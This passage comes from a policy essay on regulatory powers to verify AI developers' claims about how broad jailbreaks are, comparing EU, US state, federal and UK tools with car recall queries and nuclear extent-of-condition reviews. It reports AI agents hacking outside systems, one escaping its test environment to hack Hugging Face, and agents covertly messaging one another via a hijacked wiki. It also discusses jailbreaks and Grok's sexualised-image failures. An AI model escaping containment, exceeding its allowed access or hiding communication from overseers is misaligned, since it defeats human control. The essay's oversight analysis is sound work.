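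| New York, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services receives incident reports | Nobody, under the RAISE Act | Nobody, under that act |
| US federal government | Mostly by agreement with developers | CAISI, if the developer agrees | The Commerce Department, indirectly, by restricting exports |
| United Kingdom | Ofcom, from the online services it regulates | UK AISI, if the developer agrees | Ofcom, for those services |

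### The EU's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's powers as escalating from requests for information to evaluations and then to corrective measures.

The European Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to the text in force on its *Article 91* page. It could ask how many tasks and variants the developer tried before calling a jailbreak narrow. Each request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, so a developer risks a fine for a misleading claim in its reply that it might not risk for the same claim in a blog post.

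The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In the earlier example of a developer with $500 million at stake and a one in five chance of being caught, the extra penalty had to exceed $2 billion. A 3% fine reaches that amount when annual turnover is about $67 billion. The largest developers could face such a fine, but only if the Commission imposed the maximum.

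If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, which include large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach, which is more than almost any outside tester gets.

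The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the tests. Without logs, the developer can't train on the AI Office's test variants before the next round. But developers also use logs to spot and ban attackers, so a test without logs may overstate how useful a jailbreak would be to a criminal.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and it must consider whether they have had contracts with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but many of the best jailbreakers work for organisations that test models for developers. The Commission may have to choose between experienced testers with ties to the industry and independent ones who need longer to find the same jailbreak.

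After an evaluation, the Commission can require corrective measures and, in serious cases, request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It could therefore require the developer to fix a whole family of variants. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the AI Act was no longer only "rules on paper" and publicly raised the possibility of recalls (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

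### How the EU has used them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The best-known requests concern AI agents that attacked real organisations during the summer. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, and an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

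In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. The first two questions are about scope, and the Commission had good reason to ask them because Anthropic's own count of incidents had already risen from three to four.

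A spokesperson told Bloomberg that by early December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. So more than four months after the incidents became public, the Commission had not tested a model or ordered a fix in this case.

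A legal problem may explain part of the delay. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* notes that the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the model in the Hugging Face case was unreleased. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned whether the act applies that broadly. The exclusion shouldn't matter much in an ordinary jailbreak dispute, because the jailbroken product is already on sale. The Commission's first big test of its powers is therefore legally harder than a dispute like the one over Fable 5 would be.

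Developers are supposed to report incidents to the Commission without being asked. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives signatories five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A jailbreak that a tester finds before it causes harm probably triggers neither deadline.

The system also depends on the developer noticing an incident. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI later filed a report, but the Commission wouldn't say when it arrived, according to The Next Web.

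The European Commission can also learn of such cases through a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, both described in its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which is one of the grounds for an evaluation. A whistleblower may be the best source on a claim that a vulnerability is narrow, since employees know whether anyone looked for variants.

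Even with full access, the Commission would have to decide what counts as narrow. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. That would help a lot with jailbreaks, because a developer that stops after ten failed variants and one that stops after 1,000 can both say they found no wider form.

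### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model, so a harmless demonstration of a jailbreak wouldn't normally count, however broad the technique was.

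The more relevant part of SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models. Suppose a developer's internal tests show that a technique gets a model to do 31 of 40 tasks related to chemical weapons, but the developer tells the public that it works on only one. The attorney general could sue and try to get the test records in court.

But the ban has several gaps. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects a developer that barely searched. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it excludes capable models that needed less. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. For cyberattacks, the definition covers a model that acts without meaningful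 human oversight. An attack in which a hacker directs a jailbroken model step by step may not fit, so a developer's claim that a hacking jailbreak is narrow might not legally count as a statement about catastrophic risk.

The penalty is also small, at up to $1 million per violation. If a developer has a one in five chance of being caught, the maximum penalty deters it from misleading regulators only when honesty would cost it less than $250,000.

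New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Faster reporting would help the state learn of a failure, but neither state's law creates a team to test how far the failure reaches.

### Federal testing by agreement

At the federal level, CAISI tests models that developers choose to give it. The June 2, 2026 executive order on advanced AI provides for a clearinghouse where government agencies share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. When the Fable 5 controls ended, Anthropic promised to take part in the clearinghouse, give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, and share new safeguards for the government to test.

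These promises, particularly the one about sharing new safeguards, would be useful in a dispute about scope because government testers could check whether a fix stops variants as well as the reported technique. But "quickly" isn't a deadline, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant. A developer that honestly believes a jailbreak is narrow may never report it, even though a regulator would want to check that belief.

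### Export controls as an emergency brake

The government had one compulsory tool in June 2026, and it worked within hours. That speed is an advantage. If Amazon's technique had unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do, each day of public access could have exposed many companies to attack, and a regulator that waited a month for test results would have acted too late.

But the export controls were a poor check on the vulnerability's scope. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government never published a test of how many tasks the technique unlocked. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had triggered the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). That complaint is about the company's conduct, which doesn't show whether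 the jailbreak was narrow or broad.

The controls also restricted access by nationality, which has nothing to do with how a jailbreak works. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' citizenship, an American criminal could have kept using the technique while the company's foreign engineers lost access to the model they needed to repair.

The pressure got Anthropic to improve its fix after government testers rejected the first attempt. Commerce then dropped the licence requirement in return for security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". But outsiders still can't tell whether the government ended the controls because the jailbreak was narrow, because the new classifier was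 good or because the two sides struck a deal.

A better emergency order would expire after, say, ten days unless the government published how many tasks it had tried, how many the technique unlocked and how weaker models did on the same tasks. The government could publish these results without revealing the technique. The EU's version is somewhat more structured. The Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings, but only if the matter is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence shows that the developer broke the AI Act. But the Commission doesn't have to publish a test of how broad the vulnerability is.

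### Britain's voluntary access

UK AISI has probably done more public testing of how broad jailbreaks are than any other government body, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model or to order a developer to fix what it finds. Anthropic let it test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, then released Fable 5.1 without giving it the same chance.

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, can demand information from social networks and other services and fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. These powers depend on the kind of service, which mattered when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began editing photographs to undress the people in them.

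### Grok's restrictions and the Reuters retest

In early January 2026, people on the social network X were using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women, and some children, into sexualised images. After reports about images of minors, Grok's developer, xAI, called the failure an "isolated" lapse, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026).

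On January 9, xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying users. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that anyone could still make images in the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's spokesperson, quoted by Fortune (2026), complained that the change only made creating unlawful images "a premium service".

On January 14, X announced stronger measures that it said would stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). That is the account that replies publicly on X. X also announced further restrictions in places where such images are illegal, but didn't name the places.

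Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then tested the Grok chatbot. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person hadn't consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* carries the results:

| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
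| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The public account no longer produced images in such large numbers, so X's statement about that account may well have been accurate. But the fix did not extend to the chatbot, so someone could still generate an image there and post it on X.

The drop from 82% to 67% is weak evidence that xAI improved the chatbot between the two batches. If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The requests in the two batches may also have differed in difficulty. Of the 24 requests that failed, only seven got a message saying the request was inappropriate. The others got no reply, an error message or a picture of somebody else, so some of those failures may not have been caused by safeguards.

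Reuters also ran identical or nearly identical requests through ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which all declined. This suggests that the task wasn't too hard for current safeguards. The reporters didn't request full nudity or images of children, so their results don't show whether xAI had fixed those failures.

The retest used 98 requests and required no legal powers. A regulator could have run one on the day of X's announcement, using photographs of consenting adults, and immediately asked X about the chatbot.

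Regulators mostly opened investigations. On January 8, the European Commission told X to keep all its internal documents on Grok until the end of the year, a useful step because investigators can't examine deleted records. It announced a formal investigation on January 26. Ofcom was already investigating X, but said in February that it couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service over the creation of illegal images because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. Ofcom could therefore examine the public posts, where X had tightened the rules, but not the standalone service, which reporters had shown was still failing.

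Wayne Unger, a law professor, told Reuters that the US Federal Trade Commission could take action against xAI for unfair or deceptive practices, but he thought the states were more likely to act.

### Recall queries for cars

Car makers also have to say how widespread a fault is, because a recall lists the affected vehicles. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can open a recall query if it suspects that a recall covers too few vehicles, comes too late or doesn't fix the fault.

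In September 2015 Hyundai recalled about 470,000 Sonata cars because metal debris from manufacturing could make their engines fail. In March 2017 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia recalled about 1.2 million more vehicles with engines from the same family. That May, NHTSA opened queries into the timing and scope of both companies' recalls. In November 2020 the companies agreed to penalties totalling $210 million. They could spend some of this on safety improvements, and would owe some of it only if they broke the agreement.

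By then, the recalls covered about three and a half times as many vehicles as Hyundai's first one. The expansion came two months before the query, so the query didn't cause it. But the query showed car makers that they may later have to explain why a first estimate was too low, even if it sounded honest.

NHTSA also checks software fixes. In April 2024 it opened a query into Tesla's update for about two million cars with the Autopilot driver-assistance system, after crashes involving cars that had already received the update. An AI regulator could similarly open a query if a jailbreak works again after the developer has announced a fix.

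The method has two weaknesses when applied to AI. A developer would replace a model several times in the three and a half years that the Hyundai and Kia queries took. NHTSA also gets complaints from drivers whose engines fail, but people who benefit from a jailbreak have no reason to report it. An AI regulator would need to run its own tests to get comparable evidence.

### Extent-of-condition reviews at nuclear plants

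When a US nuclear plant has a significant safety problem, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) check whether the operator has reviewed the "extent of condition", meaning where else the same fault exists, and the "extent of cause", meaning what else the underlying cause has affected. They do this even when there are no signs that the first estimate of the problem's scope was wrong.

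For the shop chatbot that leaked its welcome code in French, checking the extent of condition would mean testing whether the shop's phone app and newer model also leak codes in French. If the cause was that the shop had tested its safeguards only in English, the extent of cause would include everything else it had tested only in English, such as a filter for abusive messages. A search for leaked codes would miss faults in that filter.

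The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can ask other companies whether they have the same problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Within two weeks, the NRC ordered the operators of all reactors of the same general type to report on the condition of their own lids within 15 days. The equivalent for a jailbreak would be to order every major developer to try the same technique and report how many times it worked.

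Reactors are easier to review than language models because engineers have drawings of every part and can usually establish why one corroded. A developer often has only a hypothesis about why a jailbreak works, so anyone conducting an extent-of-cause review of a model would have to test several hypotheses and report which ones the evidence had ruled out.

### What an equivalent for models would need

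Regulators can't require developers to review scope for every report, because developers receive far too many. They could require a review when a developer confirms a jailbreak in a high-risk subject such as hacking or biological weapons, or when it publicly describes a failure as limited. A developer could then avoid the review by saying nothing about scope, but only for less dangerous failures.

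The regulator would need access to the system as it was on the day of the report. Because safeguards change often, developers would have to save a copy of the model, its classifiers and their settings. The regulator would also need a version without safeguards, to see which tasks the model could do at all.

A regulator would also need logs to see who else had used the technique and on what. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which is too short if the regulator is slow. If a jailbreak becomes public on day 20 and the regulator asks for records on day 60, the logs from before the jailbreak became public will have been deleted. Keeping everyone's conversations for a year would seriously intrude on privacy, so a better rule would let the regulator order the developer to preserve the relevant logs as soon as it learned of a report, as the Commission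 did with X's documents.

Finding enough skilled staff is probably the hardest part. Suppose a regulator tries a technique 20 times on each of 40 tasks in each of five products. At three minutes per answer, specialists would need 200 hours to grade the 4,000 answers, which is a working week for five people. That is manageable for one jailbreak but difficult with dozens of reports a month. The regulator also needs people who can adapt a jailbreak as well as an attacker can. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading labs, according to Martino Lena. Such teams would resemble the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at nuclear plants, and they would learn the systems much faster than visitors could.

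The review also needs a deadline. A workable schedule might give the developer two days to freeze its logs and 15 days to report the number of tasks, variants and successes, then give the regulator another 30 days to run its own variants. If the developer hadn't finished its search by the reporting date, it would have to say so. A fixed date would also stop a developer from protecting itself by never running the search.

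The EU already has most of the access this would require and can fine developers for misleading answers. But it has no rule that starts a review automatically, and the AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.
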